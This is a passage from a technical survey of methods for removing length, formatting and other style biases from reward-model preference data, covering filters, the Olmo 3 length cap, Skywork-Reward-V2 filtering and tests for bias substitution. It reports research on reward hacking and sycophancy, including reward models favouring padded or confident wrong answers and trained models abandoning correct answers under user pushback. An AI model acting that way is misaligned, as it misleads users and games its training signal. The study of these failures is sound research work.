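Fein and Aranguiz-Dias applied them to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 validation pairs. They removed the pairs with the most harmful estimated effect and retrained the model. Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, a 1.5% gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. To save computation, they also left out the original posts, so the reward model could not score summaries for accuracy. The experiment is therefore a weak test of pruning in general.

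The same calculation can be used to search for bias with a different validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. The validation set was 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. Training on a label that rewards only length raises the loss on this set, and influence functions found the flipped labels more reliably than GPT-4o or several outlier-detection methods did.

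If the shorter response wins every pair in the validation set, training on a pair whose longer response deserved to win can also raise the validation loss. Deleting every flagged pair would then remove legitimate preferences along with the mistakes. Adding validation pairs in which new annotators have confirmed that the longer response is better should reduce that risk.

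## Removing pairs that style alone decides

A filter looks at one pair at a time and either keeps it or drops it. That makes filtering easy to apply, but unlike binned subsampling, it does nothing to balance the remaining pairs. Some filters therefore leave a style bias in place, and some reverse it. Four kinds are in use or have been proposed:

- A length cap drops every pair whose responses differ by more than a set number of tokens. The developer counts tokens, tries a few caps and compares the resulting models.
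- A style-only classifier, such as the logistic regression from the audit, predicts each label from surface features. The developer trains it with cross-fitting, as for importance weights, and drops the pairs with a confident prediction.
- A confidence filter starts with an ordinary reward model. The developer records the gap between its two scores for each training pair, drops the pairs with the largest gaps, and trains a new model on the rest.
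- An agreement filter collects verdicts from several judges, which can be language models or reward models, and drops pairs on which they disagree with each other or with the label.

Unlike length caps and style-only classifiers, confidence and agreement filters don't measure style directly, so they remove style-driven pairs only if those pairs are also easy for a model or disputed by judges.

### What a cap does to the balance

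The invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the discussion of subsampling also shows the effect of a cap on the length gap. The longer response wins 74% of pairs with a gap of 100 to 199 tokens, 82% of those with a gap of 200 to 399, and all those above 400. A cap just below 100 tokens drops all 330 of these pairs. Dropping every pair that a length-only classifier can predict with at least 70% confidence removes the same 330.

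A developer might prefer to drop only the pairs that the classifier predicted correctly, since a reward model learns the shortcut from those pairs. The table compares both choices with subsampling. Its last column shows the weight, per 100 tokens, that a reward model would learn if length were its only input. As before, each gap counts as the midpoint of its range, or 500 tokens for the last range.

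| Pairs dropped | Pairs kept | Longer response wins | Chosen response's average lead | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 62% | +55 tokens | +0.61 |
| All with a gap of 100 tokens or more | 670 | 54% | +9 tokens | +0.66 |
| Only those of them that the longer response won | 740 | 49% | −10 tokens | −0.34 |
| Binned subsampling | 680 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The cap removes more than 80% of the average lead, but the length weight rises slightly. The longer response still wins two thirds of the pairs with a gap of 50 to 99 tokens, and the reward model can extrapolate from those pairs to much larger gaps. If the longer response won 60% of pairs at every gap, no cap could change that rate. A cap can still help when training is short, because the first training step changes the length weight in proportion to the average lead. But subsampling keeps slightly more pairs here and removes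 the bias completely.

Dropping only the correctly predicted pairs reverses the bias, although the longer response wins 49% of the remaining pairs, which looks harmless. Among those pairs, the shorter response won all 70 in which the lengths differed by at least 100 tokens. Other corrections can also overshoot, as Wang and colleagues' length-only weights did. *BA-DPO* reports another case with R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that ordinary DPO produced, but the policy then preferred the shorter response when lengths differed.

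### The 100-token cap in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a cap used in a family of models released by the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, with DPO on preference pairs from about 260,000 prompts. In some pairs, a response from Qwen3 32B automatically counted as better than one from Qwen3 0.6B, as in the delta learning that Curci and colleagues audited. A GPT model judged other pairs.

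Both kinds of data favoured long responses. The chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens only in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. They note that longer outputs help with reasoning tasks, which is a reason to exempt mathematics and code.

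A cap this tight probably removes many pairs. In the data that Curci and colleagues generated with the same two Qwen models, the chosen response was at least 524 characters longer in half the pairs. That is about 130 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so the cap would drop more than half of the pairs generated this way.

Losing that many pairs may not matter much, because more data did not always help. With delta-learning pairs, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 examples. Losing contrast between responses could matter more. When the team updated its GPT-judged data using mostly strong models, the trained model averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 with the previous generation's data. Adding responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. If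 responses that differ greatly in quality also tend to differ greatly in length, a cap discards some of the most useful pairs.

Ettinger and colleagues tried several caps and chose the final DPO model by comparing performance with output length and by reading the models' answers, which they call "vibe tests". Length control made answers much shorter but lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH, where longer responses tend to score higher. In the vibe tests, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers.

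After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model outperformed the model without length control, which had started with higher scores. It also improved more steadily on most benchmarks. For the 7B model, the team suggests this happened because responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and a concise model can fit more useful work into that space. A policy made concise in some other way would have the same advantage, so the result is better evidence for shorter outputs than for controlling length with a cap. It also does not show whether the model stopped preferring the longer of two equally good answers.

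### Deleting formatted pairs

The crudest filter for formatting deletes every pair that contains the unwanted format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this on 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs by removing the 57% in which either response had bold text or a list. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which repeats the comparison, the training set also included planted pairs that favoured bold text and lists.

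They measured the bias on pairs of responses that differed only in format, so an unbiased model should prefer each version about half the time. The two-head model in the last column was trained on all the training pairs and uses a separate output to capture the effect of formatting, much like ODIN.

| | Ordinary training | Formatted pairs deleted | Two-head model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version preferred | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
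| List version preferred | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 7.6 points in every category. The two-head model removed the bias almost as well with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss from deletion to the smaller dataset. Training a model on a random 43% of the pairs would test whether size alone explains the loss or whether the deleted pairs were unusually informative.

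This filter also unnecessarily deletes pairs in which both responses contain a list, since the presence of a list cannot decide the label in those pairs. In the version of UltraFeedback that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of the others contained lists. If lists appeared independently in the two responses, at least one response would contain a list in 53% of pairs, and exactly one would in 43%. Deleting only the pairs where exactly one response has a list would keep nearly a fifth of the pairs the filter now removes, and probably more, since a prompt that calls for a list tends to get one from both models.

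Filtering with a style-only classifier is even more selective, because it doesn't drop pairs over formatting that doesn't predict the label. How much data is left depends on the source. In one of Curci and colleagues' delta-learning datasets, style features separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly, so a classifier filter would remove almost every pair. They used the classifier only for diagnosis, arguing that nobody can list all the relevant style features of a large mixed dataset in advance.

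Generating new pairs with nine models rather than two raised the average benchmark gain for three of the four trained models, in the best case from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The original judged dataset still did better.

A classifier filter also drops pairs the classifier confidently gets wrong, such as the 70 large-gap wins for the shorter response in the invented dataset. Importance weighting would give those pairs extra weight. Dropping pairs therefore makes most sense where one label never occurs, as in the range above 400 tokens, because weights cannot balance the labels there.

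### Removing the pairs a model finds easy

Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, shapes a reward model's scores. They used confidence-based truncation to test whether removing such pairs would help. They averaged each pair's confidence over several passes through the data, as in their analysis of training dynamics, then trained a new reward model on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the dataset.

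| Ordinary → truncated | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length–reward correlation | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 58.8% | 70% → 59.5% | 80% → 77.2% |
| Policy's average output, in tokens | 230 → 141 | 257 → 244 | 94 → 97 |
| Truncated policy preferred to ordinary policy | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The correlation fell only slightly on WebGPT and RLCD. It fell by almost half on Stack, but accuracy also dropped by 10.5 points. Length balancing removed nearly all the correlation on Stack and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The truncated policies were no better than the ordinary ones on any dataset, and simulated annotators clearly preferred the ordinary policy on two.

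Confidence shows how easily a model learned a pair, but not why. A pair can be easy because one response is padded or because one is plainly wrong, and truncation removes both kinds. It also removes pairs that the model got confidently wrong, and in most of these the shorter response won.

On WebGPT, the policy's outputs became much shorter even though the correlation hardly changed. This may be because a reward model trained on ambiguous pairs gives similar scores to most responses. The reward for extra length would then be small compared with the KL penalty, but length could still account for most of the variation in the scores.

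Singhal and colleagues also tried other cuts. When they removed the middle of the confidence range and trained on the rest, the pattern of confidence looked much the same. When they removed only the easy pairs from RLCD, the new model had low confidence on nearly every pair, as happened on WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias. They suspect that removing the easy pairs makes the problem worse because the model has even less to learn from. These observations come from plots of training confidence, so they are weaker evidence than the correlations in the table.

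Selecting pairs by difficulty can still improve general accuracy, which is also the aim of influence-based pruning. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps 10% of a Skywork dataset, chosen by the gap between a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards for the two responses. A reward model trained on this subset scored clearly higher on RewardBench than one trained on the longest 10% of pairs, so the method does more than select for length. But training on the longest pairs also beat training on a random 10%, which suggests that long responses can be especially useful for training. RewardBench does not measure reliance on length, so these results don't show whether the selected pairs increased or reduced it.

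### When judges share a bias

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the better response 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three agree on 52% of pairs, and 98% of those verdicts are right. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a shared preference for headers, so that all three are wrong together on 10% of pairs. They now agree on 73% of pairs, but only 86% of those verdicts are right, and headers caused nearly all the remaining mistakes. Keeping only the unanimous pairs therefore raises label accuracy from 80% to 86%, but it also worsens the style bias by raising the share of pairs mislabeled because of headers from 10% to 14%.

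Language models seem to share biases of this kind. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models with human annotators on 30 pairs that differed in Markdown. Four of the models chose the Markdown version between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than people did. The sample is small, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Using more capable judges may not solve the problem, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that shared errors increase with capability. *CARE* (2026) tries to estimate shared influences on judges, such as verbosity, and account for them when combining the judges' scores.

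Human annotators can share a bias too. *BA-DPO* tested Group-DRO, a training method that can correct for disagreement between annotators, on MultiPref, where several people judged each comparison. Group-DRO changed neither the length of the policy's outputs nor the policy's reliance on length, because the annotators shared a preference for longer responses.

A filter can also compare the original label with a single reward model's preference. *When Data is the Algorithm* did this for five public datasets using the reward model FsfairX, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. The researchers dropped the pairs where the model disagreed with the label, along with low-quality prompts and pairs whose chosen response scored poorly. That left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the largest of the datasets.

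The filters changed the mix of prompts. Requests for information made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but 28.5% of the filtered data, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. A Llama model trained on the filtered data had a slightly higher overall average than one trained on TuluDPO, but it scored lower on following instructions (79.4% versus 80.4%) and on a coding test (65.6% versus 67.2%). Adding back 20,000 pairs, chosen partly by type of prompt, raised these scores to 81.1% and 69.1%.

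None of those benchmarks measures style bias, and FsfairX has a strong one. When Zhang and colleagues gave it pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, it preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time and the version with lists 68.5% of the time. When two responses are close in quality, a filter based on FsfairX will therefore tend to keep the pair if the bold response is labeled as preferred and drop it if the plain one is. That removes the pairs that would teach a new model to ignore bold text.

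### The keep-or-flip filter in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from public preference datasets and built a set of about a million pairs over eight rounds. People checked some of the labels, and language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team then used two reward models to filter tens of millions of further pairs. These were the best model from the eight rounds and a "gold" model trained only on human-verified labels.

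The team kept a pair if the gold model agreed with its label and either the best model or the language-model judges did too. This left 26 million of the 40 million pairs. The team trained its main models on only these pairs, and trained an experimental model on these plus discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

To check the filter, people judged random samples of both kinds. The same test was also run with two older Skywork reward models doing the filtering.

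| Models used for filtering | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama-based model | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma-based model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models gave no improvement over the better one alone, as expected if they make similar mistakes. The gold model did far better by itself, and adding the best model helped only a little. This filter's accuracy evidently comes more from human-checked training data than from agreement between models.

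Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces spurious correlations rather than amplifying them. Human agreement is weak evidence for that, because people can share a style preference. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges liked added structure about as much as reward models did. RM-Bench provides more direct evidence:

| Base model and training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard, in points |
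|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, kept pairs | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, kept pairs | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kept pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kept and flipped pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The strongest evidence for the filter is in the last two rows, where adding flipped pairs raised Hard accuracy by 7.0 points and Easy accuracy by 0.6. That would make sense if many of the original labels mistakenly favored the better-formatted response, although the extra data may have helped regardless of style.

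The filter cannot explain the whole result, because three models trained on the same 26 million pairs have very different gaps. The Llama model's gap is less than half that of the same-size Qwen model. Models with smaller gaps also have higher normal accuracy, which is measured on pairs matched for style, so they may rely less on style mainly because they judge content better.

Human labels improved the results in experiments from the eight rounds. A model trained on the original pairs had an average benchmark score of 72.2. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human guidance, raised the score to 74.2, while the full procedure raised it to 79.0. Adding flipped pairs brought a further 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it.

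The labelling method also mattered. In a separate test, labels from annotators who read only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who followed the full protocol, which required them to look up facts and have code run, improved it by 3.2 points. Checking facts should make annotators less likely to choose a response for its appearance.

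These experiments report average scores, not separate Easy and Hard accuracies, so it is unclear how much the filter contributes to style resistance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, a Skywork model. That result also can't separate the filter's effect from that of the human labels.

### How complete a filter has to be

Even an accurate filter misses some pairs. To test how few missed pairs can create a bias, Zhang and colleagues first deleted every pair containing the format in question from the UltraFeedback data. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses were identical except that the chosen one had bold text or a list.

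| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 test pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, was enough to create a strong preference for bold text. If style-decided pairs make up 20% of a dataset, a filter that removes 95% of them would still leave pairs equal to 1% of the original data, which is more than 0.7%.

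The experiment is close to a worst case because only formatting could explain the labels of the added pairs, and the deletion had removed every natural pair that might have contradicted them. In real data, the responses also differ in content, and the plainer one sometimes wins. The number of pairs with a formatting difference that remain after filtering therefore matters less than how often the formatted response wins them.

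Deleting every formatted pair doesn't guarantee neutrality. The reward model trained without any bold text still preferred it slightly, at 57.5%. When Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained without formatted pairs to label data for DPO, the resulting policy used more bold text and lists than the model it started from. With no examples of either format, a reward model relies on associations from its earlier training. A developer who deletes formatted pairs could put back a few hundred, with the formatted response winning half of them, to give the new model some evidence that formatting should not decide the score.

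## Testing the retrained model for lost accuracy and remaining bias

A balanced dataset does not guarantee an unbiased reward model. On RLCD, balancing left nearly all of the correlation between length and reward. To measure a correction's effect, the developer trains one reward model on the original pairs and another on the corrected pairs, with the same settings. If the correction discarded pairs, a third model trained on a random subset of the original pairs, equal in size to the corrected set, shows the effect of having less data. The developer repeats each run with several random seeds.

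### Six tests

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs balanced in the same way as the training pairs. A preference for length earns nothing on this test set, so a drop here means that the model has become worse at judging content. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.9 points, and a gap under two points could be chance.
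2. Split that accuracy by whether the longer response is correct. A model that has lost a length shortcut gets worse on one half and better on the other. If it gets worse on both, it has lost something more useful.
3. Compute the correlation between length and reward among several responses to the same prompt, and average it over prompts. A small positive value can be legitimate.
4. Test features that the correction left alone. The developer can repeat the audit's regression with the new model's choices in place of the annotators' labels, and can edit test responses to add headers, flattery or expressions of doubt.
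5. Check each type of prompt separately, above all the length-sensitive ones where a longer answer is often better. An average can hide serious damage to one type, as it did with the refusal pairs in patterning.
6. Use the reward model to select or train responses, and measure what comes out. The cheapest version is best-of-N selection, in which a fixed language model writes, say, 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

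In the second test, the two halves contain different pairs, so one half may simply be harder. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem in their test on school mathematics by using concise and padded versions of the same correct answer.

The third test has to work within prompts, because selection only compares responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three models. The pooled figure therefore made the correction look far better than it was.

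The 64 responses can also approximate full reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the developer weights each sampled response by $e^{r/\beta}$, the weighted average of any feature estimates its average under that policy. For example, if three responses of 300, 200 and 100 words have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, the plain average is 200 words and the weighted average is 258. With a small β, nearly all the weight falls on one response and the estimate becomes noisy.

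If retraining doubled every score in the same example to 4, 2 and 0, the ranking and every accuracy figure would stay the same, but the weighted average would rise to 285 words. A correction that widens or narrows the spread of the scores therefore changes how strongly training changes the policy, so the developer should compare the scores' standard deviation before and after the correction.

### Reading the results

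These results are invented. The language model that writes the 64 responses averages 220 words.

| | Original data | Success | Over-correction | No effect | Bias moved to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on balanced pairs | 66% | 68% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| Longer response correct | 82% | 71% | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| Shorter response correct | 50% | 65% | 76% | 50% | 65% |
| Length–reward correlation | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
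| Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt, in points | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy on length-sensitive prompts | 70% | 70% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Best of 64: average words | 310 | 240 | 140 | 305 | 240 |
| Best of 64: average stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Best of 64: correct answers | 60% | 63% | 52% | 60% | 54% |

In the success column, accuracy falls by 11 points on the half where the longer response is correct, because the model has lost a shortcut. The 15-point gain on the other half more than offsets this loss. Overcorrection reverses the gap between the halves, lowers accuracy on the length-sensitive prompts and makes the model select shorter responses than a random choice would. In the fourth column, every result stays within a few points of the original model's, which suggests that the correction was too weak or that the model learned its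 preference from something else in the pairs.

A correlation near zero can also come from a model that has learned almost nothing, as may have happened on WebGPT. Such a model would score near 50% on both halves.

The last column matches the success column on every test with fixed pairs and on the length of the selected responses. Only the last two rows show that selection now favours confident wrong answers.

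### How a removed bias can move to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome reward bias substitution. It can happen even when the correction works exactly as intended:

1. The reward model relies on several features that carry some information about quality, such as length and expressed confidence.
2. The correction removes its reliance on length.
3. Training still pushes the policy towards whatever raises the rest of the score.
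4. Where the policy ends up depends on how length, confidence and quality vary together in the starting model's own responses. A benchmark made from other models' responses doesn't contain that information.

Their proof uses normally distributed features, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let each response have a quality $q$, a length $\ell$ and an expressed confidence $k$, each with a standard deviation of one, and let the score be a weighted sum of them with weight $g$ on length. Training with the KL penalty then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Setting the weight on length to zero therefore changes the trained policy's averages by

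$$\Delta q = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\rho_{q\ell}, \qquad \Delta k = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\rho_{k\ell}$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation among the starting model's responses. With $g = \beta$, four starting models give four outcomes:

| In the starting model, longer responses are | $\rho_{q\ell}$ | $\rho_{k\ell}$ | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
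| Worse, less confident | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| Better, less confident | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, equally confident | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Measuring quality and the other features on the optimised policies, before and after the correction, separates the four cases. Every score computed on the test set is identical across the four rows, because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in each. Knowing the true quality of every test response would not change this, nor would adding more features or test pairs.

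The proof shows only that a fixed test can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the reward models worked for best-of-N selection and 0.61 with how well they worked for PPO. So a fixed benchmark is a reasonable way to discard bad reward models, but a good score doesn't prove that a correction succeeded. The proof also applies only when the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting model. If developers test on the starting model's own responses, they can measure the correlations in the table, and weighting those responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ uses that information.

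### The length-penalty experiment

To produce substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork-V2 reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
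|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy without answer options | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens compared with no penalty, but the policy got far more trivia questions wrong and its stated confidence rose slightly. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have reported a success. The policies trained without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

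Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models already scoring confident answers higher. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the overconfidence comes from additional mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether confidence affected the reward model's scores more in the penalised policy's responses. The trivia figure at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

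Some of the damage may also have come from overcorrecting for length. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256, while the strongest penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment covers one reward model, one policy and one set of prompts.

### What carries over to corrected data

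This experiment changed the reward during reinforcement learning and did not subsample, weight or filter any preference pairs. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a reward model trained on corrected data.

The recommended measurement applies fully to changes to the data, because it compares two policies regardless of how their rewards came to differ. The impossibility proof covers only corrections that subtract one feature's contribution from an existing score and leave the score's reliance on every other feature unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for changes to the data as well, but they do not prove it.

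Retraining on corrected data can also cause substitution more directly. The new model learns all its weights again, so once length stops predicting the label, it may rely more on confidence or formatting than the old model did. The developer might catch this by running the fourth test on fixed pairs. That test would not reveal substitution caused by a subtracted penalty.

A reward model that penalises length could also end up favouring agreement with the user, because agreement is associated with shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after accounting for the model and the prompt. The association is observational, however, and the length-penalty experiment found no significant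 change in how often the policy gave up a correct answer under pressure.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Most of these works change the loss, the model or the scores. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. These include the tests of length balancing by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. For two others, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation, and one of those two is a method that three of the same researchers had helped to devise.
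- In twelve, the resulting policies or selected responses improved, but the researchers did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- In thirteen, the evidence does not isolate the effect on a policy's quality. Patterning is in this group because Wang and colleagues trained reward models but no policies.

The finding is that measurements are missing, not that the 25 works without direct evidence of harm failed. Some of them probably succeeded. Lamparth and colleagues also set the standard themselves, and earlier researchers had no reason to aim for it.

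Their re-evaluation shows how much the result can depend on the reward model. They used best-of-64 selection with five reward models and compared the responses chosen before and after each correction. With the curve-fitting method, the new choices won 48.2% to 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. With this method, the new choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for the fifth.

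### Recommended checks

For a correction to the data, their recommendations amount to the following:

- Run best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run with the old and new reward models, from at least two starting models of different families.
- Write down in advance which features should not change, including at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when the target is length. Report how each one moved.
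- Measure quality with something independent of the reward model, such as known answers or human judgement.
- Report the standard deviation of the reward scores on a fixed set of responses, before and after.
- Repeat the correction with preference labels from a different source, such as people instead of a language model, because the features may correlate differently there.
- If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version beats the original model, the correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something that readers value.

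Partial strength means stopping subsampling before the longer-wins rate reaches one half, or moving each importance weight part of the way back towards 1.

The selection test takes little compute. Lamparth and colleagues used about 33,000 responses from a one-billion-parameter model, 64 for each of 512 chat prompts, and the same responses can be used to test every reward model being compared. A clean result indicates that the bias did not move to listed features such as confidence or sycophancy, but it could have moved to a feature that is not on the list.

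Unlisted features that a reward model favors can be strange. An audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite tested 17 attributes on the reward model from the length-penalty experiment and found 10 that the model rewarded but a strong language-model judge disfavored. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official.

### Biases that remain in five reward models

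Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for several such biases in March 2026. Three are from the Skywork-V2 series, whose developers filtered millions of pairs. The fourth is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is a DeBERTa-based model from 2023.

| | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when correct answer expresses doubt, in points | Sides with user's wrong suggestion |
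|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

For the third column, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. For the last column, they used only questions that the reward model otherwise got right and added the user's own wrong guess to the prompt.

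The Skywork model in the bottom row did very well on RM-Bench, where its Easy and Hard accuracies differed by only 10.5 points. But an expression of doubt lowered its accuracy by 27 points, and it followed a wrong suggestion almost a third of the time. Resistance to length and Markdown is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to other biases.

The order of options in the prompt also affected the scores. When the prompt listed possible answers in a sentence, the bottom-row model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, but its accuracy on one of the other benchmarks did not change. Rewards also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

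A developer could count phrases that express doubt and balance them the same way as bullet points. Agreement with the user is harder to balance, because a program that counts words cannot tell whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for agreement in three preference datasets, including Anthropic's dialogue data. Preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Balancing agreement across the whole dataset would therefore remove the preference for appropriate agreement along with the preference for flattery.

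Fein and colleagues encountered the same problem when they removed directions inside the models. Removing the direction associated with doubt nearly eliminated the accuracy loss in the table, but removing the one associated with agreement often made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Their experiments used questions with known answers and trained no policies, so they do not show how much of each bias a policy would learn.

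### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Filters can't detect some biases because no individual pair shows them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the preference data for Olmo 3, the models trained with the 100-token length cap. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, challenged each answer with one of 11 messages such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 7B model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

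The training data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and in those both responses made a reasonable update. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response accepted a false premise, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.

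The sycophancy came mainly from the delta-learning half of the data, which pairs responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped all the labels, so that the smaller model's responses counted as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

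DPO's loss suggests why. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

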